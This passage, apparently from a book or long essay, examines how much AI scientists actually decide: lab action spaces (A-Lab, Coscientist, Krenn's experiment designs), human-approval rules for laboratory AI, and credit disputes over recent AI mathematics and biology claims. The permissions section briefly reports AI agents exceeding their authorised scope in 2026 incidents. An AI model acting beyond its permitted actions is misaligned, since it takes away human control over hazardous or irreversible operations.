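One way to reject such concepts is to count the cost of defining them. King suggests Minimal Message Length, a method that prefers the model $M$ with the smallest total

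$$I(M,E) = I(M) + I(E \mid M)$$

where $I(M)$ is the length of the model's description and $I(E \mid M)$ is the length of the description of the evidence, given the model. "Robust" saves nothing, because its definition simply lists the survivors. The concept $p$ from the earlier example does better if more than one rule uses it. Counting words as a rough measure of length, defining it takes eleven ("$p$ means" plus the nine-word rule), and each use takes one. Two rules that rely on it therefore need 13 words in total, compared with 18 if both spell it out.

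Neural networks can also form concepts without naming them. King points out that protein models trained without labels for structure develop internal representations of it. To use such a concept in a theory, somebody has to find it inside the network and work out what it means. This problem is still unsolved for networks with billions of parameters.

King describes the claim that language models solve predicate invention as a research programme, not a finished result. In his view, a new concept has to shorten the description of the observations, support correct predictions, play a part in explanations and survive experiments. Prolog can check a concept against the examples and premises it receives, but only new observations can show whether the concept corresponds to anything in nature. Mendel's factors passed such a test when predictions based on them matched the offspring of new crosses.

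## Instruments, materials and permitted actions

An AI scientist can test a hypothesis only with the actions in its action space, which are the experiments, measurements and operations it is able and permitted to carry out. Its equipment, materials and software determine what it is able to do. People decide what it is permitted to do, and they may rule out actions that the equipment could easily perform. King writes that the actions of existing AI scientists usually come from a small vocabulary that people defined.

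### From choosing an experiment to building an instrument

A system can control its experiments to very different degrees. Take a laboratory that studies how yeast survives heat. Its software might have any of four abilities:

1. **Selecting.** It picks an experiment from a list or a range of settings, such as one of ten incubator temperatures.
2. **Composing.** It combines known operations into a protocol that nobody wrote for it, such as a warm hour, a cold hour and then a hot one.
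3. **Inventing a measurement.** It finds a new way to observe something, for example by working out that the gas a culture gives off shows when its cells begin to fail.
4. **Building an instrument.** It designs and commissions apparatus that the laboratory lacks, such as a chamber that heats a single cell within a millisecond and films it.

Adam and Eve only selected, as do most self-driving laboratories. Many of these choose temperatures, concentrations or compositions within ranges that people set.

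The boundaries between these abilities aren't sharp. A long enough list of settings includes experiments that nobody has imagined, and rearranging old parts can produce a new instrument.

### A-Lab

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, makes inorganic powders by mixing ingredients and heating them. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how it tried to make compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so. For each target, it worked as follows:

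1. A model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes by analogy with similar materials, and a second model proposed a temperature.
2. Robots mixed the powders, put them in crucibles and loaded them into one of four furnaces.
3. When a sample had cooled, the robots ground it up and measured it by X-ray diffraction, which identifies crystals by the pattern of X-rays they scatter.
4. Software estimated how much of the sample was the target. If the target made up no more than half, a planning program chose new ingredients.

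The planning program learned from failures by recording which pairs of substances had reacted and what they had formed, so it could skip recipes that would only lead to the same intermediate products. It also avoided intermediates that left little energy to drive the final reaction. Avoiding them increased the yield of one calcium iron phosphate by about 70%.

In 17 days, A-Lab tested 353 recipes and made 36 of its 57 targets by selecting from the actions available to its planning program. When a reaction is too slow, chemists often grind the product up and heat it again at a higher temperature. A-Lab could grind and heat, but regrinding a product and reheating it wasn't one of the available actions. Szymanski and colleagues did this by hand with some of the failed samples and obtained two more targets. The chemistry was routine, but A-Lab would have needed to compose a protocol to do the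 same.

The paper originally claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets, or 43 with human help. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 and concluded that none was new. In many of the predicted crystals, each element had its own positions, but in a real sample two elements may be scattered at random over the same positions, and chemists often already know the scattered version. Leeman and colleagues think this explains about two thirds of the claimed successes. They also found that the automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable, and argue that anyone claiming a new material has to test whether known materials explain the data just as well.

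In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes. They then re-examined the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the successes and found the other four inconclusive. But they count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so the figure of 36 measures how often A-Lab made roughly what it was told to make, not how many discoveries it made.

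Access to more techniques would have helped with some of these errors. X-ray diffraction may fail to distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one if the elements have similar numbers of electrons. A chemist can then use another technique, whereas A-Lab had only diffraction. But Leeman and colleagues found many of the problems in the same X-ray data, which suggests that better analysis would have caught those without new equipment.

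A-Lab also worked in open air, so it couldn't handle materials that react with air. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide* (2026) describes a successor that works under air-free conditions and uses AI agents to design experiments. The agents can study air-sensitive materials only because people built a different laboratory.

### Coscientist and cloud laboratories

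According to King, the language model in Coscientist, a chemistry system from 2023, planned syntheses, searched technical documentation, wrote code to control robots and ran experiments to optimise reactions. A system that can read a manual can use operations that nobody programmed into it, but King adds that such systems generally recombine procedures from their documentation or training data.

Even recombination is harder than it looks, because written protocols leave out many details. King gives the example of an instruction to incubate yeast "with shaking overnight", which could mean 12 hours or 24, at 20 shakes a minute or 400. Experienced scientists fill such gaps with tacit knowledge, the practical know-how they seldom write down. Software has to specify every number, and a wrong one can change the state of the cells and therefore the result.

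Some systems check their protocols before they run them. King describes agents that extract a reaction procedure from a paper, translate it into a chemical programming language, find any operations that the hardware doesn't support and revise the code. This check also limits the system to operations its hardware already supports.

Cloud laboratories offer a wider choice of equipment. A user specifies an experiment through software. Robots and trained technicians then carry it out and send the data back over the internet. Emerald Cloud Lab is a commercial example, and Carnegie Mellon University has built a large academic laboratory on the same platform. An AI system with access to one could combine many more operations than a single workbench allows. It would still be limited to operations the provider already offers, and it couldn't use samples that don't travel well. King considers these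 laboratories less suitable for work that needs improvisation, custom-built apparatus or an expert's manual skill, which is where new measurements and instruments often begin.

### What it takes to invent an experiment

King thinks researchers have paid relatively little attention to automating the invention of experiments. In the novel-experiment problem, as he defines it, a system is given a hypothesis, background knowledge, a set of materials and a description of what the laboratory can do, and must generate a valid protocol whose possible outcomes distinguish the hypothesis from its alternatives.

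The yeast strain that needs arginine after losing gene G shows what this involves. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that G encodes an enzyme for making arginine, and $H_2$ the hypothesis that G switches on another gene, K, which encodes one. Suppose biologists already know that yeast without K needs arginine too, and that the laboratory can only delete genes, add arginine and measure growth. Deleting G, K or both makes the yeast depend on arginine under either hypothesis. For every experiment $e$ in the action space $A$ and every outcome $y$,

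$$P(y \mid e, H_1) = P(y \mid e, H_2)$$

The Bayes factor is then always 1, so the odds stay the same no matter how many experiments the laboratory runs or how it orders them. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* derives a condition of this kind for laboratories that adapt their experiments as they go.

To tell the hypotheses apart, a system first has to find an observable difference between their predictions. If G switches on K, cells without G should make few RNA copies of K, and giving them a version of K that is always on should let them grow without arginine. If G encodes a different enzyme in the pathway, the always-on K shouldn't help.

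Next, the system needs an intervention and a measurement that reveal the difference. Measuring the RNA would require an instrument the laboratory doesn't have. The result could also mislead, because the strain without G grows only when it has arginine, and cells with plenty of arginine may turn K down anyway. Keeping K always on would require a new intervention but no new instrument, since the laboratory can already measure growth.

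The last requirement is a protocol the equipment can run. The system has to specify how to insert the DNA, what to grow the cells in and how long to grow them. Inserting DNA may itself slow growth, so a comparison group should receive the same DNA without K. King also wants the plan to account for which reagents are in stock, which instruments are free and how long the samples last. If the laboratory can't insert DNA at all, the system needs another experiment or laboratory.

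A current language model could probably suggest the always-on K, because biologists use such genes routinely. That would be a useful form of composition. Inventing a measurement is harder to hand over because the system must work out what an unfamiliar signal would mean without an established procedure to copy. King suggests testing new protocols in simulation first. Simulation can rule out impossible schedules and unsafe movements but can't show that the experiment will work.

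### Telling a failed experiment from a failed theory

Suppose the strain without G receives the always-on K and still can't grow without arginine. G may not control K, or the inserted gene may be defective. If the two hypotheses started at even odds, and such insertions work 70% of the time, the probability that G controls K is now

$$P(H_2 \mid \text{no growth}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.23$$

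A system that ignored the possibility of a defective gene would set this probability to zero and might never return to a hypothesis that is still quite likely. A better test would be to insert the same always-on K into the strain that lacks K, where a working copy should restore growth under both hypotheses. If growth returns, the inserted gene works and $H_2$ is probably wrong. If it doesn't, the first result gave almost no information about G, and the odds go back to about even.

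This is a practical version of what philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem. An experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the sample, the instrument and the analysis. King writes a measurement as

$$z = g(q, s, e) + \varepsilon$$

where $z$ is the signal, $q$ the quantity of interest, $s$ the state of the instrument, $e$ the environment and $\varepsilon$ the error. A change in $z$ needn't come from a change in $q$. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends keeping separate records of what the software commanded, what physically happened and what the instruments observed. A robot may receive a command to dispense 100 microlitres and dispense less because of a blockage. If the system learns only from a final score, a badly executed experiment and a badly chosen one can lower the score by the same amount, so the score doesn't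 show which to fix.

A-Lab failed to make 17 of its targets, and people worked out why. Szymanski and colleagues attributed 13 of the failures to experimental obstacles, such as slow reactions or an ingredient that evaporated, and three to errors in the calculations that had predicted the target's stability. The calculations had already ranked the remaining target as less stable than its competitors. Regrinding and hotter furnaces fixed two of the slow reactions. They probably would not have helped with a compound of ytterbium, molybdenum and oxygen, which more accurate calculations would probably show to be unstable.

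### Mario Krenn's computer-designed experiments

The physicist Mario Krenn has produced the strongest counterexample to King's claim that AI systems rarely invent experimental technologies. In 2014, as a student in Vienna, he wanted to observe a particular quantum state. Physicists do this by sending laser light through an arrangement of lenses, crystals and mirrors. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, Krenn and his fellow students spent months at a blackboard without finding an arrangement that worked. He then gave the problem to Melvin, a program he had written, which found one by the next morning. His adviser, Anton Zeilinger, thought the design counterintuitive because it was asymmetric, although the desired state was symmetric. Making the experiment work took four more years.

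Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that Krenn's programs have since designed ways to produce complex entanglement (correlations between particles that classical physics can't explain) and extremely sensitive gravitational-wave detectors. They say that no human physicist could find these setups, and that laboratories have carried out many of the experiments. Robert Fickler, who worked with Krenn on Melvin's first success, told Quanta Magazine that the advance was more about speed than creative insight. He said the students could have found the design themselves, though he admitted that they hadn't.

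In such a search, the program invents the arrangement. People supply the components, a simulator that calculates what each arrangement would do, and the objective, such as a certain quantum state or high sensitivity to gravitational waves.

Finding the arrangement can be very difficult. A laboratory bench with 15 places, each able to hold any of ten components, would allow $10^{15}$ arrangements. A computer simulating a million per second would need more than 30 years to try them all. Using familiar parts does not count against a design either, since the inventors of the telescope used lenses of kinds that spectacle makers already sold.

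The simulator is a more serious limit. King points out that a simulation can't reveal phenomena absent from its model. In 1895, Wilhelm Röntgen noticed a fluorescent screen glowing near a covered electrical tube, and within weeks he was using X-rays to photograph the bones of a hand. A simulator written the year before would not have predicted the glow. Krenn's method can find unexpected uses for known physics, but it can't find an instrument that depends on an effect missing from the equations. It also needs equations that are accurate and quick to compute, which are available in quantum optics but not to a biologist who wants a new test for a poorly understood disease.

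People also had to decide that an instrument was needed and then build it. Leaving construction to people matters more for a gravitational-wave detector than for an arrangement of mirrors on a table, because existing detectors have arms several kilometres long. Even so, Krenn's programs did creative work that physicists normally do, in a field where physicists had tried and failed. This shows that a system can be very inventive in designing instruments without having any say in which scientific problem they address.

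Using such a design elsewhere requires understanding it, which Krenn and Champion say usually takes weeks. In 2021, Krenn's group introduced Theseus, an algorithm that represents an experiment as a graph, a network of points and lines, and removes whatever the solution doesn't need. The researchers chose this form because it was easy to read, and people can usually understand the result immediately. One solution dealt with entanglement between qubits, which are quantum systems with two basic states. The researchers saw why it worked and generalized it to systems with more states.

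### Experiments with people online

An AI system doesn't need robots if its instruments are software. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ran psychology research through the recruitment website Prolific and the online experiment host Pavlovia. It chose hypotheses, calculated how many participants it needed, wrote the recruitment code, analysed the data and drafted the papers. A project took about 17 hours of processing and cost about $114, plus roughly $4,500 to pay the participants.

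People supplied the instruments: tests of visual working memory and of mentally rotating objects, and a questionnaire about how vivid people's mental images are. The system had to look for relationships between these. It recruited 288 people for its first study and used the same data for two more. It found no correlation between performance on the two tests and no sign that people with vivid imagery are more influenced by what they have just seen. The third study found negligible links between memory precision and spatial reasoning. The system had calculated that this study needed 566 participants, but only 277 provided usable data, so the result is weaker than the design required. Several of the researchers work for Explore Science, which owns the system, and nobody independent of the project ran these tests of its abilities.

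The system had to use the specific tools that an ethics committee had approved, even though it could write code and a new memory test is only a web page, which is easy to build compared with laboratory equipment. The system could also have launched the first study with a single command, but Wehr and colleagues chose to check the settings and launch it by hand. Two experimenters monitored messages from participants. In this case, permission limited the system's actions at least as much as ability did.

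### The manual work that remains

King writes that robots can now perform most routine operations in chemistry and biology laboratories. People still load plates, open packages, replace pipette tips, remove waste, calibrate instruments and deal with faults. A robot needs good perception and dexterity to do these seemingly simple jobs in a room that changes. Most automated equipment therefore sits in a fixed layout, and even switching to a different brand of container may require substantial reprogramming.

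Mobile robots can take over some of this work. King cites one that moved around an ordinary laboratory and operated instruments designed for people while searching for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to drive reactions. Elsewhere, as in the Chalmers yeast study, people still provide the link between machines.

King argues that replacing a bottle of reagent shouldn't count against a system's autonomy the way supplying the key idea would. That is reasonable for most manual work, but repairs can involve scientific judgement. A technician who notices a clogged nozzle, discards the plate and repeats the run has decided that the experiment failed and that the result shouldn't count against the hypothesis. If each new assay takes experts months to program, they also largely decide which assays the system can choose.

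### Actions that need permission

People impose some limits on laboratory AI deliberately, and better robots won't remove them. Le Cong, a Stanford professor and co-founder of LabOS, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that instructions to laboratory AI should include the sentence "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." The AI would carry out routine work freely, while scientists set the objectives and constraints, interpreted the results and managed the risks. The proposal addresses a real risk, since AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026, and developers tightened the limits on them.

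Science would slow down if people had to approve everything. A-Lab tested about 21 recipes a day. If each had needed ten minutes of a chemist's attention, approvals would have taken three and a half hours a day, and requests made at night would have waited until morning. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) points out that research rarely follows a fixed plan, because an unexpected result or a new paper can change what is worth doing next. A rule that stops the system whenever it departs from the protocol would therefore often stop it when something interesting had happened.

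Cong's rule wouldn't necessarily require 21 approvals a day, because one protocol can cover many recipes. A protocol such as "Mix any of these 40 powders and heat them to between 500 and 1,000 °C" would allow thousands. But a broader protocol also permits more combinations that nobody has thought about.

King would instead require human authorisation for actions that are hazardous or irreversible, and he wants physical safety devices that the AI can't override. In some invented cases, the two rules give different answers:

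| Action | Approval under Cong's rule | Approval under King's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Heat a harmless powder, as the protocol states | No | No |
| Regrind and reheat the powder, which the protocol doesn't mention | Yes | No |
| Use up the last of a rare sample, as the protocol states | No | Yes |
| Add a toxic gas that the protocol doesn't mention | Yes | Yes |

King's rule would have let A-Lab regrind its failed samples without waiting for approval, if its software had been able to. But the rule depends on somebody recognising the hazard in advance, and King warns that individually permitted operations can add up to an unsafe sequence. Cong's rule catches some dangers that nobody foresaw, but it also interrupts harmless improvisation. A laboratory could reduce these interruptions by listing the kinds of improvisation that are safe and easy to undo, such as regrinding, and requiring approval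 for any other departure from the protocol.

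## Who made which decision in reported AI discoveries

When a company announces that its AI has made a discovery, it usually describes what the system did more clearly than what people did before, during and after the run. To understand the human role, it helps to ask who chose the problem, who defined success, who supplied the representation (the language for stating the problem and its possible answers), who chose the methods, who selected the results to announce, and who checked them.

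The last two questions concern work that people do after the system has finished, but this work affects how impressive the system looks. A system with a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems will solve about five on average. A press release about those five would leave out the 95 or so failures.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a mathematics test whose six questions all have public answers. They designed it partly in response to Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, who had complained in a lecture that companies announce successes but not failures. Companies also often don't disclose the cost, how much mathematicians guided the system, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

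Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of mathematical problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that catalogues them, and 652 were still open in August 2026. He chose 68 for the test. His main condition was that a solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He calls the choice "very personal and subjective", and seven of the problems concern one of his favourite topics.

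The selection mattered because many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier were obscure. Mathematicians had forgotten them until the website listed them, and solving them took only small changes to well-known techniques. Epoch AI ran the test, and its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved only three to five problems as important and difficult as these 68.

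Each problem is a statement in the proof assistant Lean. Fifty came from a library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed the translations.

Writing a problem in Lean also requires decisions. One famous problem is to find how many colours it takes to paint a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, but a system taking this test can only prove or disprove a statement. The researchers therefore replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each number. When Erdős had left a question vague, Bloom picked the version he thought best captured its spirit.

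The systems chose their own methods without human guidance. They could run code and search 476,000 mathematics papers but had no internet access. Each system had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A separate program accepted a proof only if it proved exactly the original statement or its negation.

Epoch AI tested five models on 68 problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, Astra solved three more. It made two or more attempts at most of the problems it didn't solve. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

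One of the five is the first problem on Bloom's website, which Erdős posed in 1931, when he was 18. Take the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8. Every selection from them has a different sum. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 have the same property, although the largest of them is smaller. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest number, $N$, can be in a set of $n$ numbers with this property. He conjectured that $N$ could never fall below some fixed fraction of $2^n$. The fraction is 0.5 for the first set and about 0.44 for the second, and the best earlier construction had brought it down to about 0.22. Astra proved that no such limit exists. For any positive number $\varepsilon$, however small, there are sets with

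$$N \le \varepsilon \, 2^n$$

Erdős supplied the question and the concepts it uses. Astra found a way to answer it by building a sequence of matrices with certain properties and turning them into sets of numbers. Bloom changed the representation, but only after Astra had the answer. To understand the proof, he restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, because he found them more natural.

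By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved, many by proofs that OpenAI released that month. This is strong evidence that AI can solve important problems, because Bloom had finalized the list before anyone had the answers.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that proving a conjecture is not evidence that AI can find conjectures worth proving. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work it is often much harder to discover the statement of a crucial lemma (an intermediate result) than to prove it. A system that proves a difficult conjecture may have to find its own lemmas, so it can do some of the work Litt describes. But someone else has decided that the conjecture is worth the effort.

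### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could develop a singularity, in which its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an internal system had proved that a singularity can form.

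OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is the company's own account of how this happened:

1. On 1 September, OpenAI's staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They set a group of AI agents to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems.
2. They gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups. Some groups tried to prove that the motion always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down.
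3. They also set some easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours.
4. The staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium Prize Problems and gave them the Euler solution.
5. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the others.
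6. A group of about 10,000 agents found a proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean.

According to this account, the agents did the mathematics, since the staff's later instructions drew on results that the agents had found. But the staff made decisions that the leader of a research group would make. They recognised that success with the Euler equations made Navier–Stokes more promising, dropped the other problems and decided when the groups should share ideas. The agents had no chance to make those decisions, so the run doesn't show whether they could have.

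Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* cites an estimate by Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI that the computing cost several million dollars, so a mistake would have been expensive.

The general approach came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had worked out how to build a singularity from an infinite sequence of layers, each a solution without a singularity. But combining the layers could make the external force that drives the fluid irregular, and the Clay Institute's version of the problem requires a smooth force. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's system appears to have closed this gap. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

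A dispute about more recent work is harder to settle. The rumours turned out to concern Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been using models from several companies, including OpenAI. By 22 August they had a proof, checked in Lean, that the Euler equations with an external force can break down. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had benefited from this work.

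OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of it before publication. It accepts that the pair were first with their version of the Euler problem, and points out that its own proof concerns a version without an external force. But it says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If so, OpenAI might be unable to tell whether an idea in the proof came from its agents or a customer. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes this as a question of whether scientists can safely use the companies' tools for unpublished work.

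The rumour influenced the choice of problem, whatever happened to the data. Human mathematicians also turn to problems they hear are close to being solved, but they can't assign 10,000 colleagues to one within a week. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao warns that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas because even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort.

The Lean check established less than it first appeared to. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, and also that the formal proof matches the written one. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found in October that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution and the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI says its models may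 have produced two distinct proofs, in which case mathematicians have been trying to follow one that the computer hasn't checked.

On 26 October, OpenAI claimed three more results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics, rests on a sound foundation. The proof concerns another Millennium Prize Problem. The company published the AI's output for the other two results but withheld the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Other mathematicians can't check the claim until the proof is released.

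### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. It sorted them into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough.

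The model's success rate may differ from the roughly 9% given by dividing 372 by 4,000, because one family may answer several of the problems and OpenAI may have left out correct solutions that it considered minor. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. That would show how often the model fails and which kinds of problem are still too hard for it.

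Nobody outside OpenAI knows who chose the 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted anyone at the company had thought of some of the questions, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked.

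If they are right, this could be the best evidence so far that an AI system can choose research problems that specialists find interesting. But there are more ordinary explanations. A program could have collected the questions from the literature, where many open questions are very specific. Some might go against expert opinion because OpenAI gave the model both a conjecture and its opposite, as it did with Navier–Stokes. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing its list of problems with the source of each.

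The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* mentions speculation that the manuscripts were a by-product of training, in which companies reward a model for answers that a computer can check. If so, OpenAI may have chosen many of the problems, whoever first posed them, because their answers were easy to verify.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's disclosure that most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. One exception was a result about the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. A person also edited that manuscript to make it easier to read.

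OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one instruction to one agent. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* adds that some results took several attempts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland says people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

The company didn't publish its instructions, so outsiders can't tell whether they contained mathematical hints. It did publish the instructions for an earlier proof, and Sutherland told Scientific American that most of that text was there to get the model to put in enough effort. Such instructions can greatly affect the result without containing the key idea.

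Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed the three papers because of errors. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), the cause was a sign error in a proof, and OpenAI revised fourteen other papers. Some revisions were minor, but others repaired arguments that didn't work.

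About 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Sutherland expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that some of these results could be faulty.

Engadget wrote that an advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed OpenAI's reported breakthroughs, but International Business Times reported that the group hadn't endorsed them. The group's own comments fit the second report better. In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the group describes the release as the start of a process in which people still have to understand the results and connect them with existing mathematics.

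### AI research inside AI companies

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says people still set its research priorities, which leaves the choice of field and main problems to humans. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

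In a September post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used its R&D Automation Index to report that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic uses "leads" for work that Claude carries out under human supervision, which doesn't necessarily include deciding what to investigate.

The index measures how much of the work Claude leads, which can differ from its share of the decisions. If a manager chooses all of a team's 100 equally large tasks and Claude leads 26 of them, the index is 26%, even though Claude chose none of the tasks. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work. An independent team with access to the same records could check those ratings, but for now the index is Anthropic's assessment of its own product.

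In another Anthropic project, automated alignment researchers (agents that study how to make AI behave as intended) received ten failures to work on, so they didn't have to decide which failures mattered.

People outside the company judged the results in the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents handled the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome.

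Two cases are far too few to contradict Anthropic's figure, and an author may harshly judge somebody else's answer to the same question. The results are also compatible, because much of a company's work is engineering with a clear goal, which is the kind of work the agents in the study could do.

### Co-Scientist

Google DeepMind's best-known biology case concerns how bacteria spread antibiotic resistance. *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives the company's account. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA move between species of bacteria. In 2024 he described the problem to Co-Scientist, which gave him five possible explanations within two days. The one it ranked first matched his team's unpublished result that the DNA acquires tails from viruses and uses them to get into new hosts.

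Part of this answer was already public. In 2023, Penadés's group published *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*. A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria, so the title alone contains the idea that the DNA uses viral tails. New Scientist reported in 2025 that Co-Scientist had received this paper. The unpublished part was that the DNA could take tails from different viruses and so reach different species.

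That was still a useful step, and the team had not found it easy. But Co-Scientist started with the team's published findings and a question that Penadés had framed after years of research, when he already knew the answer. It also proposed only a hypothesis, which his team had already shown to be true through experiments. It therefore did not repeat a decade of work in two days. A single match also doesn't show how often Co-Scientist's first choice is right.

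A second case is closer to a fair comparison, because nobody knew the answer in advance. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and helped the cells regenerate.

Five drugs are a small sample. If the two effective ones had been distributed at random among the five, both would have been Co-Scientist's suggestions 30% of the time. The result is also weak evidence of whether Co-Scientist can choose a research problem, because Peltz chose to study fibrosis and to consider only existing drugs.

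### Robin and Anthropic's enzyme system

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, did more of the intermediate work. Ghareeb and colleagues asked it for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness (*Robin*, 2025). It read the literature and suggested helping certain cells in the retina clear away debris. It then proposed a laboratory test and some drugs to try.

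People chose the disease, and the AI system Robin chose the biological mechanism and the measure of success in the laboratory. After people ran the experiments, Robin analysed the data, suggested a follow-up experiment and proposed more drugs. Its best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The tests used cultured cells, so they can't show that the drug helps patients.

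The newest biology case is also the most disputed. The Economist reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September 2026 that his company had used Claude to discover a potential successor to CRISPR, a widely used gene-editing tool. Reuters reported a more modest claim by Anthropic, that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system.

In *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The New York Times then asked what Claude had contributed. A research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the group had already chosen the problem and done much of the groundwork. Claude could still have noticed something the group had missed, but saying it "discovered" the result would credit it with far more than that.

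The Copenhagen group's complaint resembles Buckmaster's. In both cases, scientists used an AI product for their research, and its maker then announced a related discovery. A company could investigate such a complaint by comparing its own records with the dates and contents of the users' conversations. But it would be investigating itself, and it can't publish the conversations without the users' consent.

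### Dividing the credit

Mathematicians have long given separate credit for posing a problem and for solving it. Erdős is famous for the problems he posed, and the people who solved them got credit for the solutions. As with Adam, a system can still get credit for solving a problem that a human chose, but it has not done the research by itself.

Credit for the ideas in a solution is harder to assign. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, mathematicians recognised very similar ideas in earlier papers that the proof didn't cite. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Wood says that a human who knew those papers and didn't cite them would be guilty of professional malpractice.

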